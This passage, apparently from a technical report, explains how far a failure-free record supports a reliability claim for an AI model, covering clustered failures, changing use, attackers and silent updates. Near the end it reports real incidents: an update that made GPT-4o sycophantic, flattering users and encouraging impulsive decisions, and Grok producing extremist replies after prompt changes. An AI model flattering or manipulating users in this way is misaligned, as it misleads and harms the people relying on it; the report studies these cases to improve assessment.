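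With λ = p this reduces to (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the zero-failure bound. With λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound for small p rises tenfold, from 3/n to about 3/(n(1 − λ)). The invented assistant's 3,000,000 clean sessions then bound p at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. With λ = 0.99 the bound is one in 10,000. A clean record is evidence about how often runs of failures start but not about how long they last, and the failure probability depends on both.

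At the extreme, λ = 1, a failure never follows a success, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − p for every n. A system with p = 1/1,000 then either fails in every session, with probability 1/1,000, or never fails. Its record is clean 99.9% of the time, however many sessions it covers. The 95% upper bound on p from a clean record is therefore 0.95, and further clean sessions never lower it.

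### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who is unsure about λ can put a prior on it as well as on p, but few assessors could justify every part of a joint prior on the two. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the beliefs the assessor can justify. The assessor considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test results.

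The simplest case assumes that sessions are independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% sure that p, the probability of failure per session, is at most one in 100,000, and who wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. The prior that fits this belief and gives the least confidence in the claim puts 75% of its weight at exactly one in 100,000 and 25% just above one in 10,000. The first value gives the lowest chance of a clean record among systems that meet the one-in-100,000 goal, and the second gives the highest chance among systems for which the claim is false. With this prior, 30,000 clean sessions give 97.8% confidence in the claim.

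This caution requires more testing even when independence is not in doubt. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many clean demands an assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. With the uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that p is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000, the number rises to 46,861. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the conservative result converges to the ordinary one.

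Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst-case prior doesn't represent what the assessor believes. The assessor commits only to a few stated probabilities, and which of the priors that fit them is worst depends on the claim. For example, the prior that is most pessimistic about p may not be the most pessimistic about the next thousand sessions.

### The theorem

Salako and Zhao's earlier paper applies this method to doubt about independence. The assessor starts with an ordinary prior distribution for p, a probability that sessions are negatively dependent (λ below p), and a probability that they are positively dependent (λ above p). The assessor must also have moderate initial confidence in the target, meaning that the probability of meeting it is at least as high as the probability of negative dependence, and the probability of missing it is at least as high as the probability of positive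 dependence.

The four beliefs don't specify which values of p go with which kind of dependence. The worst-case prior therefore pairs positive dependence with systems that miss the target and sets λ to 1, which gives them the best possible chance of a clean record. It pairs negative dependence with systems that meet the target and sets λ to 0, which gives them the worst chance. In the rest of the prior, sessions are independent. Salako and Zhao prove that no other prior consistent with the four beliefs gives lower confidence, after n clean sessions, that the system meets the target.

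They illustrate the theorem with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which British assessors had set for a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant. Three imagined assessors hold different Beta priors for p. All three priors have a mean of one in 10,000, and they put about 60%, 63% and 83% of their weight at or below the target. Each assessor is 90% sure that sessions are independent and splits the remaining 10% equally between positive and negative dependence. Salako and Zhao plot the results as curves. Working through their formula gives these approximate values for the lowest confidence in the target:

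| Clean sessions | Beta(2, 20,000) | Beta(1, 10,000) | Beta(0.1, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 63% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 65% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 17% | 91% |

If the assessors had assumed independence, their confidence after 20,000 sessions would have been 91%, 95% and 99.5%, and all three would have passed 99.9% by 100,000. With 5% doubt about independence, each assessor's confidence rises at first, peaks and then declines. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence tends to zero whenever the assessor gives positive dependence any probability. The decline can be very slow, though. The third assessor, whose prior puts the most weight on very small values of p, is still about 83% confident after a billion clean sessions.

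Almost all of the weakening comes from the 5% probability given to positive dependence. Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect. When Salako and Zhao varied the probability of negative dependence, the curves did not visibly move. If λ = 0, a failure never follows another failure, and the probability that a failure follows a success is p/(1 − p), which for p = 0.0001 is 0.00010001. Forbidding two failures in a row therefore makes little difference to a system that rarely fails.

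### Three hypotheses

A smaller example shows the same rise and fall, and a reader can check it with a calculator. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant thinks that one of three things is true:

- The assistant fails once in ten million sessions, independently. The developer gives this a probability of 0.90.
- It fails once in a thousand sessions, independently. This gets 0.05.
- It fails once in a thousand sessions, and failures are fully clustered, so λ = 1. This also gets 0.05.

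Each clean session multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the chance of a clean session under that hypothesis. At 30,000 sessions a day, the second, third and fourth rows of the table correspond to one day, 100 days and 1,000 days.

| Clean sessions | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe, independent | Chance if unsafe, clustered | Confidence that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
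| 30,000 | 0.997 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.473 |

For the last row, multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0.90 × 0.0498 = 0.0448 for the safe assistant and 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.0500 for the clustered one. The confidence is 0.0448/(0.0448 + 0.0500), or 0.473.

All of the rise in confidence that the assistant is safe comes from the first day. An unsafe assistant with independent failures would average 30 incidents a day, so one clean day rules it out. This raises confidence only to 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, because the clustered assistant is just as likely to produce a clean day as the safe one. A safe assistant that fails once in ten million sessions would average three incidents over 1,000 days, so it has only a 5% chance of a clean record that long. The clustered assistant has a 99.9% chance, so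 a clean record of 1,000 days lowers confidence that the assistant is safe.

If the developer had ruled out clustering and given the second hypothesis the full 0.10, their confidence would have passed 0.9999999999 on the first day and stayed there. The 0.947 ceiling matters more in practice than the later decline because it applies after a single day. No number of clean sessions can remove the 5% doubt about clustering. A developer who wants to be 99% sure needs to start with less than about 1% probability on the clustered hypothesis, and to justify that figure with other evidence, such as an inspection of how sessions share state or a test designed to trigger the failure.

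### Is the fall an artefact?

The fall in confidence doesn't require λ = 1, the unrealistic case in which an assistant either fails in every session or never fails. Suppose the third hypothesis is an assistant with bad spells that last a million sessions on average, or about a month of traffic, and take up a thousandth of all its sessions. A bad spell then begins about once in a billion sessions. The chance of 30,000,000 clean sessions is 0.97, compared with 0.999 under perfect clustering, and the developer's final confidence is 0.48 instead of 0.473. The fall depends on bad spells starting less often than a safe assistant has incidents, which for these numbers requires spells longer than about 10,000 sessions, or eight hours. Staff would probably end a spell sooner than that if the failure were conspicuous. A failure that people overlook could last for weeks, but then the premise that people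 notice incidents is also in doubt.

Salako and Zhao similarly answer the charge of extremism by arguing that an assessor who has not ruled out the worst-case beliefs must take their consequences seriously or find the evidence to exclude them. They list ordinary reasons why a clean record may mislead. The test inputs may all have been easy, the procedure that generates tests may never reach the failure region, or the *oracle*, the means of telling right answers from wrong ones, may be faulty. In each case, a clean record is likely whether or not the system is safe. The clustered hypothesis can represent all of these cases, including a monitor that cannot recognise the failure in question. Salako and Muhammad also call it "misguided" to complain that conservative inference is too conservative, since it can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow.

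This reply defends the result as a minimum, not as a good estimate. The theorem assigns all the clustering to systems that miss the target. If the developer instead thinks clustering is equally likely in safe and unsafe assistants, the 0.05 for clustering divides into 0.045 for safe assistants and 0.005 for unsafe ones, and the 0.95 for independence divides in the same 9-to-1 ratio. Confidence after 30,000,000 clean sessions is then 0.946. As the record grows longer, confidence eventually returns to its starting value of 0.90 but never falls below it. A long clean record undermines the developer's initial belief only if they have some reason to connect clustering with unsafe systems, or no reason to deny the connection.

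Another objection is that the lowest failure rate the developer in the example considers is one in ten million, so a very long clean record counts against the only safe option. Salako and Zhao anticipate this in their earlier paper, where preliminary results suggest that some belief in a fault-free system brings the conservative result much closer to the ordinary one. They work this out in their later paper for a reactor protection system simple enough that it could be free of faults, with an assessor who is 70% sure that it is. Confidence in the one-in-10,000 target then never falls as clean tests accumulate, and it rises towards about z/(z + d), where z is the prior probability of a fault-free system and d is the probability of positive dependence.

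The same change mostly removes the problem for the invented assistant. If the developer assigns half of its 0.90 confidence to a failure probability of exactly zero, confidence that p is at most one in ten million is 0.940 after 3,000,000 clean sessions, 0.904 after 30,000,000, and never below 0.90. But an assessor may not be justified in holding such a belief about an AI model. Salako and Zhao say that self-driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Likewise, an assistant cannot be expected never to make factual errors or give bad advice. A failure probability of zero is easier to defend when something outside the model prevents the incident, for example when the claim is that an agent will not delete a database and the agent has no permission to write to it.

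### When a failure helps, and when independence is harmless

The earlier paper requires the assessor to supply a whole distribution for p. The 2024 paper requires only their confidence that p meets some engineering goal, a lower limit for p, and the probabilities of positive and negative dependence. It also covers records that contain failures and shows that, surprisingly, a few failures can leave the assessor more confident that p meets the goal than a clean record of the same length would.

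Suppose one of the 30,000,000 sessions is an incident and the sessions on either side of it are fine. An assistant whose failures are fully clustered can't produce that record, because another failure would follow each one. This rules out the third hypothesis, and the first day already ruled out the second. The developer's confidence jumps from 0.473 to almost 1. Unlike a clean record, a single isolated incident shows that the failures can occur without clustering and that someone would notice them.

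Incidents don't generally help a reliability claim. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving example, the target is one fatal event per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers in the United States. Each additional failure greatly increases the number of miles needed to reach a given level of confidence, and failures in consecutive miles increase it further. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's probability of positive dependence is at least as high as their confidence in the engineering goal, the lowest confidence in the target is zero however many miles the cars drive afterwards. The same happens if the failures are consecutive and the assessor considers negative dependence that likely. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check for these cases before they start testing, because the testing would be futile.

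Early in testing, the conservative result is often close to the ordinary one, which assumes independence, and it stays close for longer when the assessor starts out very confident in the target. The two are also close when the probability of positive dependence is small compared with the doubt the claim allows. How small it must be depends on whether the system could be fault-free. For 100,000 clean runs, Salako and Zhao calculate a 99% upper bound on p of 0.000037 if the system could be fault-free and the runs are certainly independent. This bound rises as the assessor's belief in positive dependence grows. If the system can achieve at best one failure in 100,000 runs, the bound under independence is 0.000047. But with a 0.35% probability of positive dependence, they report a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

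How much a small doubt about independence weakens a claim depends less on the length of the record than on the assessor's other evidence. Salako and Zhao recommend checking each case by calculating the confidence first with independence assumed, then with a few per cent of doubt about it. If the two results are close, the assumption was harmless for that claim. If they are far apart, the claim depends on independence, and the assessor needs evidence for that assumption, which the clean record cannot supply.

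### What the model leaves out

The Klotz model is a deliberately simple extension of the independent one. It treats all failures alike, so a typing error counts the same as a leaked password. It also assumes that sessions run one after another and that each depends only on the one before. But an assistant runs thousands of sessions at once, and clusters of users and common causes connect sessions that may be hours apart. An assessor who doubts the Klotz model can repeat the analysis with a more general one, and Salako and Zhao propose models with a longer memory as future work.

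The model also assumes that p and λ stay the same from the first session to the last. Salako and Zhao point out that this excludes software updates that remove faults or accidentally add them, and conditions that are harsher at certain times of year. The conservative bound therefore accounts for dependence between sessions but not for changes in the system or how it is used. When failure probabilities change over time, Salako and Zhao suggest estimating the chance that a stated number of future sessions will pass without failure, instead of estimating p.

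## When the mix of use changes over time

An assistant's failure probability p can rise even if its developer changes nothing, because p is an average over all uses and people change how they use the assistant.

To put this in a formula, divide the sessions into kinds of use, such as chat and agentic work. If kind k makes up a share w_k of all sessions and fails with probability f_k, then

p = w_1 · f_1 + w_2 · f_2 + … + w_m · f_m

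The system determines the f's and its users determine the shares. Suppose the invented assistant never fails in chat and fails in one agentic session in 10,000. While 1% of sessions are agentic, p is one in a million. If agentic use grows to half of all sessions, p rises to one in 20,000. The assistant used to average three incidents in 100 days, and now it averages three every two days. (A rare and dangerous kind of use can also hide behind a good average when the mix never changes, which is a separate problem.)

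### A bound for the new mix

The developer doesn't know the f's, but a clean record limits them jointly. Let n_k be the number of recorded sessions of kind k. If sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record is the product of the terms (1 − f_k)^(n_k). As before, the developer rules out any combination of f's that gives the record less than a 5% chance. Because ln(1 − f) is never above −f, every remaining combination satisfies

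n_1 · f_1 + n_2 · f_2 + … + n_m · f_m ≤ 3

The left side is the number of incidents to expect over the whole record. The record therefore allows at most three expected incidents, but they could all belong to one kind of use. Now let v_k be the share of kind k in the new mix. The new failure probability is the sum of the terms v_k · f_k, or equivalently of (v_k/n_k) · (n_k · f_k), so it is at most

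3 × (the largest v_k/n_k)

If 1% of the 3,000,000 recorded sessions were agentic, there were 30,000 agentic sessions and 2,970,000 chats. When agentic use reaches half, the largest ratio is 0.5/30,000, and the bound is three times that, or 1 in 20,000. This is fifty times the original bound of one in a million, and it exactly equals the failure rate of the assistant in the example above. Between 1% and 50%, each additional percentage point of agentic use adds one in a million to the bound.

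All of these bounds follow from the same inequality, so the 5% risk of error covers every possible mix at once. The developer can wait to see which mix appears and then calculate the bound for it.

The bound gradually falls as failure-free sessions accumulate under the new mix. With 15,000 agentic sessions a day, two failure-free days double the agentic count and halve the bound. Returning the bound to one in a million takes 98 failure-free days, almost as long as the original record.

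### Tests that do not match use

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out this bound for nuclear protection systems, where the kinds of use are the different plant incidents that should trigger a shutdown. The first condition for statistical testing in the safety standard IEC 61508 is that tests follow the same distribution as real demands, but assessors can never be sure of that for rare events. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula replaces the 3 with the numerator for whatever confidence level the assessor wants. At every level, the bound grows by the same factor, which is the largest ratio of any kind of use's new share to its old share.

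They also compare the loss to throwing away recorded sessions until the rest match the new mix. For the assistant, that means discarding 2,940,000 chats and keeping the other 30,000, along with all 30,000 agentic sessions. The result is 3/60,000, which is again 1 in 20,000.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the mix of tests matches the mix of demands in operation, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises 51-fold, to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%, because the approximation is loose for a class with only six tests. Running 300 more tests of that class in advance, 10% more testing overall, would have kept the bound to about 0.2%.

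The same remedy works for an AI model if the developer can foresee which use will grow and can test it realistically beforehand. If the developer knows only that no kind of use will exceed half of the total, a one-in-a-million claim requires 1,500,000 failure-free sessions of each kind.

Averaging over the kinds of use, instead of taking the worst one, can give bounds that are too low, as Bishop and Povyakalo show for an earlier formula by Ehrenberger. For the invented assistant, that formula gives about 1 in 40,000, half the proper limit, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that all the risk is in agentic work.

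### What counts as one kind

The bound treats each kind of use as having a single failure probability. Sessions of the same kind can differ in risk, as long as the mix within that kind stays the same. Agentic work, for example, includes both renaming a file and migrating a customer database overnight. Suppose 1,000 of the 30,000 agentic sessions ran unattended, and that unattended sessions then grow to a quarter of all use, while supervised agentic sessions make up another quarter. Counting the two separately gives a bound of 3 × 0.25/1,000, or about 1 in 1,300. Treating them as one kind gives 1 in 20,000.

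Dividing sessions into finer kinds makes the assumption safer but the bound weaker. If each kind has only one session, the bound is useless. As with clusters of sessions, a record with no failures can't show which division is right. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest grouping inputs that a program handles alike, or counting how often each segment of its code runs. That suits a conventional program, whose engineers can trace which path each input takes. A language model has no such ready-made division, so the developer has to choose the kinds by judgement or from data on milder, more frequent failures.

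A new kind of use is also likely to come from few people at first. If 300 customers each ran 100 of the 30,000 agentic sessions, and outcomes for the same customer had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would reduce the sample to about 594 effective sessions. The bound would then be about 1 in 400 when agentic use reaches half of all sessions.

### Use that the record does not contain

If a kind of use never occurred in the record, its n_k is zero and the record puts no limit on its failure probability. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, deal with this by assuming the worst. Their example is a camera component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and must not miss more than 0.2% of them without a warning. Tests can cover German streets. They can't cover everything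 outside that scope, such as a trip across the border to France or a new design of sign, so the calculation counts every out-of-scope case as a failure. If o is the out-of-scope share and t is the failure rate that the tests support, the bound is

t · (1 − o) + o

Kläs and colleagues let o increase with time because conditions drift away from those in the tests. They estimate it from records of where cars have driven, how often signs change, and expert judgement, since statistics alone can't supply it. With o at 0.05%, the tests have to support a failure rate of about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. A satellite position check that detects when the car has left Germany would recover some of that margin. Kläs and colleagues would not make the same allowance for software that flags unfamiliar inputs in general, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs to measure how many it catches.

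This treatment matters little when the target is 0.2%, but it is severe when the target is one in a million. If one in 10,000 of the assistant's sessions is a kind of use missing from the record, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. To stay near one in a million, the developer would have to exclude all but about one such session a month, which is infeasible for a general-purpose assistant whose customers keep trying new things.

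Assuming certain failure is too pessimistic for most new uses. For example, an assistant is unlikely to delete a database the first time it writes a sonnet. But its clean record on earlier uses doesn't justify a lower failure probability. The developer needs other grounds, such as tests of the new use or the assistant's lack of permission to delete databases.

### Drift without categories

Sometimes the developer can't list the kinds of use and knows only that use is drifting. *Conformal prediction* is a method for putting an error margin around the output of any predictive model. The analyst runs the model on past cases, ranks its errors and chooses a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. If past and new cases are exchangeable, the margin has at least a 90% chance of covering the next case. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove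 a limit on how far that chance can fall below 90% when the cases are not exchangeable.

Their result uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The analyst fixes a weight for each past case in advance, usually giving recent cases more. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average distance between the past distributions and the present one. Suppose each case has 99% of the weight of the one after it. If the distribution shifts by at most ε per case, the loss is at most 200ε. If the distribution instead changed only once, 500 cases ago, the loss is at most 0.99^500, or under 1%.

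Barber and colleagues tested weighted margins on two and a half years of data on electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a target of 90% coverage, standard margins achieved 85.2% and weighted margins achieved 89.0%. Shuffling the data raised the standard margins' coverage to 89.9%, so drift caused the shortfall.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that weighting can shrink the effective sample size until the results become unstable. The crudest version for the invented assistant is to keep only the last ten days, which leaves 300,000 sessions and a bound of 1 in 100,000. If the developer knows the kinds of use, this discards useful data, because a chat from the first day is as informative about chats as one from the hundredth, as long as the system is the same.

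A bigger obstacle for rare failures is that the loss is added to the failure probability. Suppose the agentic share rises steadily by one percentage point over the 100 days. The daily distributions then differ from the last day's by up to half a point on average, so the loss could be a full point, 10,000 times the original bound. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an added loss can be substantial when the target is extremely low, and give a multiplicative version that requires stronger assumptions.

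They also prove a tighter result in which only changes in the model's errors count, so a harmless change of topic does not weaken the guarantee. For a clean record, though, the errors that count are incidents. To use this result, the developer would need to know how the incident rate differs between old and new sessions, which is the original question.

An older method, which Barber and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and others (2019), reweights past cases to match the new distribution. It requires knowing, exactly or nearly so, the ratio of each input's new probability to its old one. When the inputs are kinds of use, Bishop and Povyakalo's growth factor is the largest of these ratios.

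| Method | What the developer must know about the change | Result for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and Povyakalo | new share of each kind of use, or a cap on it | 1 in 20,000 if agentic use goes from 1% to half |
| Kläs and colleagues | share of use that the record lacks | about 1 in 10,000 if one session in 10,000 is new |
| Barber and colleagues | how fast the whole distribution moves | about 1 in 100 if agentic use gains one point over the record |

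### How use has changed

The mix of ChatGPT use changed a lot within a year. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to classify about 1.1 million sampled conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of messages a day rose nearly sixfold, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. From July 2024 to July 2025, writing fell from 36% of use to 24% and technical help from 12% to about 5%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. The share involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 when OpenAI released new image features.

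Most of the shift away from work use came from existing users changing their habits, so a developer can't avoid the problem by restricting a reliability claim to long-standing customers.

If these broad topics were the right kinds of use, the change in mix would weaken the bound only moderately. Among the shares listed here, images and other media grew the most, to about 3.5 times the earlier share, so a record without failures from the summer of 2024 would support an upper bound on the failure rate about 3.5 times as high a year later. Finer topics would probably show larger growth. The sample also covers only consumer plans, and Chatterji and colleagues think technical help may have declined because programmers moved to other products.

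Anthropic tracks use of its Claude models in its Economic Index. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, slightly more than in the previous edition. The figure for February was 19%, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which contains notes on the March edition. In that edition, Anthropic (2026) concludes that use had diversified. According to the notes, Anthropic had also switched to a newer version of the US government's job classification, so some of the apparent change may come from new labels.

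Those editions relied on seven-day samples. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously and found cycles that a single week would miss. Personal use accounted for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on 16 April. Weekly cycles barely distort a record of 100 days, which contains 14 weekends. But a record that ran from June to September could contain few tax sessions, so the developer would learn little from it about the following April.

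Agentic use has also grown in practice, as it does in the invented example. Anthropic says that most Claude use a year earlier was conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. Topic labels can miss this change. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a single human prompt. Both would count as "writing", although a person has far more chances to catch a mistake in the chat.

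Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. A developer who watched only the median would have missed this change in the sessions where an agent had the most opportunity to do damage. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, use could become riskier without a new model.

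Even counting sessions can be difficult. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group API requests from customers' agents into sessions. For that traffic, the n_k in the formula are unknown, and the nearest substitute is a count of individual actions.

### Users who trust a clean record

People may change how they use a model because of its track record. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Some of this may be selection, since people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach their 750th session, and some users are adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they still supervise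 the agent, letting it act and stepping in when something looks wrong.

The bound for a new mix would work well if only the share of sessions with automatic approval changed. If 20% of recorded sessions ran with automatic approval, an increase to 40% at most doubles the bound, and a complete switch multiplies it by five. This holds only if the unattended sessions are of the same kind as before. But users who have seen a hundred days without a failure may also hand over work they used to do themselves, such as running payroll, and the record may contain no sessions of such work.

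The rate of harm can rise more if everyone was careful throughout the record. Suppose a person approved every action in all 3,000,000 sessions and stopped 95% of the harmful ones. A clean record then means that harm gets past review in at most about one session in a million, but the assistant could still attempt harm in up to one session in 50,000. If users take the clean record as a reason to stop reviewing, the rate of harm p can rise twentyfold. The developer can avoid this problem by logging the harmful actions that reviewers stop as well as those that get through. If there were none of either in 3,000,000 sessions, the assistant attempts harm in at most about one session in a million, whatever the reviewers' catch rate.

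A clean record tends to make later use riskier than the use it covers, because users check less and delegate more. An incident would probably have the opposite effect.

### Attackers

Attackers choose requests they expect to work and try others when those fail, so a fixed mix of requests can't describe their behavior. A cap on attackers' share of traffic still bounds the overall failure rate, because the inequality holds for every mix, including one an attacker chooses after studying the model's record.

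Suppose attackers can supply at most one session in 1,000. If they are limited to kinds of request already in the record, the bound rises to only about four in a million, even if they all choose a kind with only 1,000 clean sessions. If they invent a new method, the record doesn't show how often it succeeds, and the bound becomes about 1 in 1,000. The many attacks that failed during the record limit the success rates of only the methods they used, and an attacker will have selected a new method because it is different.

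The cap on the share of hostile sessions is hard to justify, since a jailbreak that spreads on a forum can quickly raise that share. Limits on how many requests an account can send and filters that the developer can update quickly help to hold it down, but a record without successful attacks can't be used to measure how well they would work against a new method. Usage studies don't supply a figure for the cap either. Chatterji and colleagues left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, which are the most likely to belong to attackers.

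## Updates to the model, its system prompt and its serving software

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. Developers change AI products every few weeks, sometimes every few days, and customers keep using them under the same name. If the invented assistant's developer replaces it on day 86, the record from the first 85 days is evidence about a system that no longer runs.

### What can change behind one name

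Developers often change a model's weights after release by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o received five major updates in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same name.

Other parts change more easily. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and the new text enters every later session. Staff adjust the thresholds of safety filters, the separate programs that block some requests and replies. Routing software determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Servers also round numbers as they calculate. *Quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, increases the rounding, which can change the model's next word. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds distillation to this list,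 in which a model is replaced by another that has learned to imitate it.

Businesses that build on someone else's model reach it through an API. Many providers offer "pinned" versions, which suggest that the model behind a given name will stay the same, so outsiders rarely check whether it has changed, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). But a provider can change the servers that run a model without changing its weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a business that relies on a provider's model cannot freeze its product after certification, because the provider may update the model without the business's involvement.

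### Splitting the record by version

Suppose the invented assistant went through seven versions of equal length in its 100 days. The current version has then run about 430,000 sessions without a failure, so its zero-failure bound is 7 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If the developer instead released the current version yesterday, it has run only 30,000 sessions, and the bound is 1 in 10,000.

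Sessions with earlier versions cannot lower that bound. As with kinds of use, the incident-free record is consistent with up to three expected incidents in total, and all three could belong to the present version.

The release schedule therefore limits what a developer can claim from the record alone. With a new version every week, no version serves more than 210,000 sessions, and the bound never falls below 1 in 70,000. To claim one in a million, the developer would need either 100 days without a change or 14 times the traffic.

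Changes in the system and in its use have multiplying effects on the bound. If 1% of the present version's sessions were agentic and that share grows to half, the bound rises fiftyfold, from 7 in a million to about 1 in 2,900.

### When nobody knows the date

These calculations need the date of the last change. An outside assessor may not know it and can't infer it from a failure-free record, because the days before and after the change look the same. With no other information, the assessor has to allow for a change made a minute ago, in which case the calculations give no bound.

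Suppose the assessor knows that the developer makes about six changes every 100 days, at random times, but not when. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the assessor can allow 2.5% for a change more recent than assumed and 2.5% for a clean run that was due to luck. The chance of a change is about 6% a day, or 2.5% in ten hours, so the assessor can count only the last ten hours, or about 12,700 sessions. Dividing 3.69, the numerator for 97.5% confidence, by 12,700 gives a bound of about 1 in 3,400. With a known date and 430,000 sessions since the change, the bound would be about 1 in 140,000. Leaving the date out of the release notes makes the bound about 40 times weaker, even if the update was harmless.

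### Updates that went wrong in 2025 and 2026

The table lists nine changes that three companies later acknowledged as mistakes.

| Change | Live | Use affected | Time until withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, new weights | from 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 4 to 5 days |
| Grok, system prompt | 14 May 2025 | replies on X | a few hours |
| Grok, old instructions restored by a code update | 7–8 July 2025 | replies on X | 16 hours |
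| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers | from 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days |
| Claude, corrupted output | from 25 August 2025 | some requests to three models | 8 days |
| Claude, faulty choice of the next word | from late August 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | from 4 March 2026 | users who kept the default, as most did | 34 days |
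| Claude Code, lost reasoning | from 26 March 2026 | sessions resumed after an idle hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code, limit on answer length | from 16 April 2026 | three models | 4 days |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Results from OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand. Two days after the rollout finished, staff judged the model's behaviour unacceptable, changed the system prompt that night, and began restoring an earlier version the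 next day.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the effects of combining them.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters for more than a day before blaming an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 in the morning. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*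 (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that a code update had brought back obsolete instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI attributed the problem to the system prompt and not to the underlying language model. If that is right, the same weights could have had no such failures under the previous prompt and still failed under the new one.

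### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that did not change the model's weights. In one, the routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

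Treating the two sets of servers as two kinds of use shows how such a change affects a reliability claim. If 0.8% of the invented assistant's 3,000,000 clean sessions had run on the wrong servers, the evidence about those servers would consist of 24,000 sessions. When the share of sessions on those servers rises to 16%, the bound on p rises twentyfold, to 20 in a million, even though the model and both sets of servers are unchanged. Sticky routing weakens the evidence further, because the 24,000 sessions then come from fewer users and are correlated.

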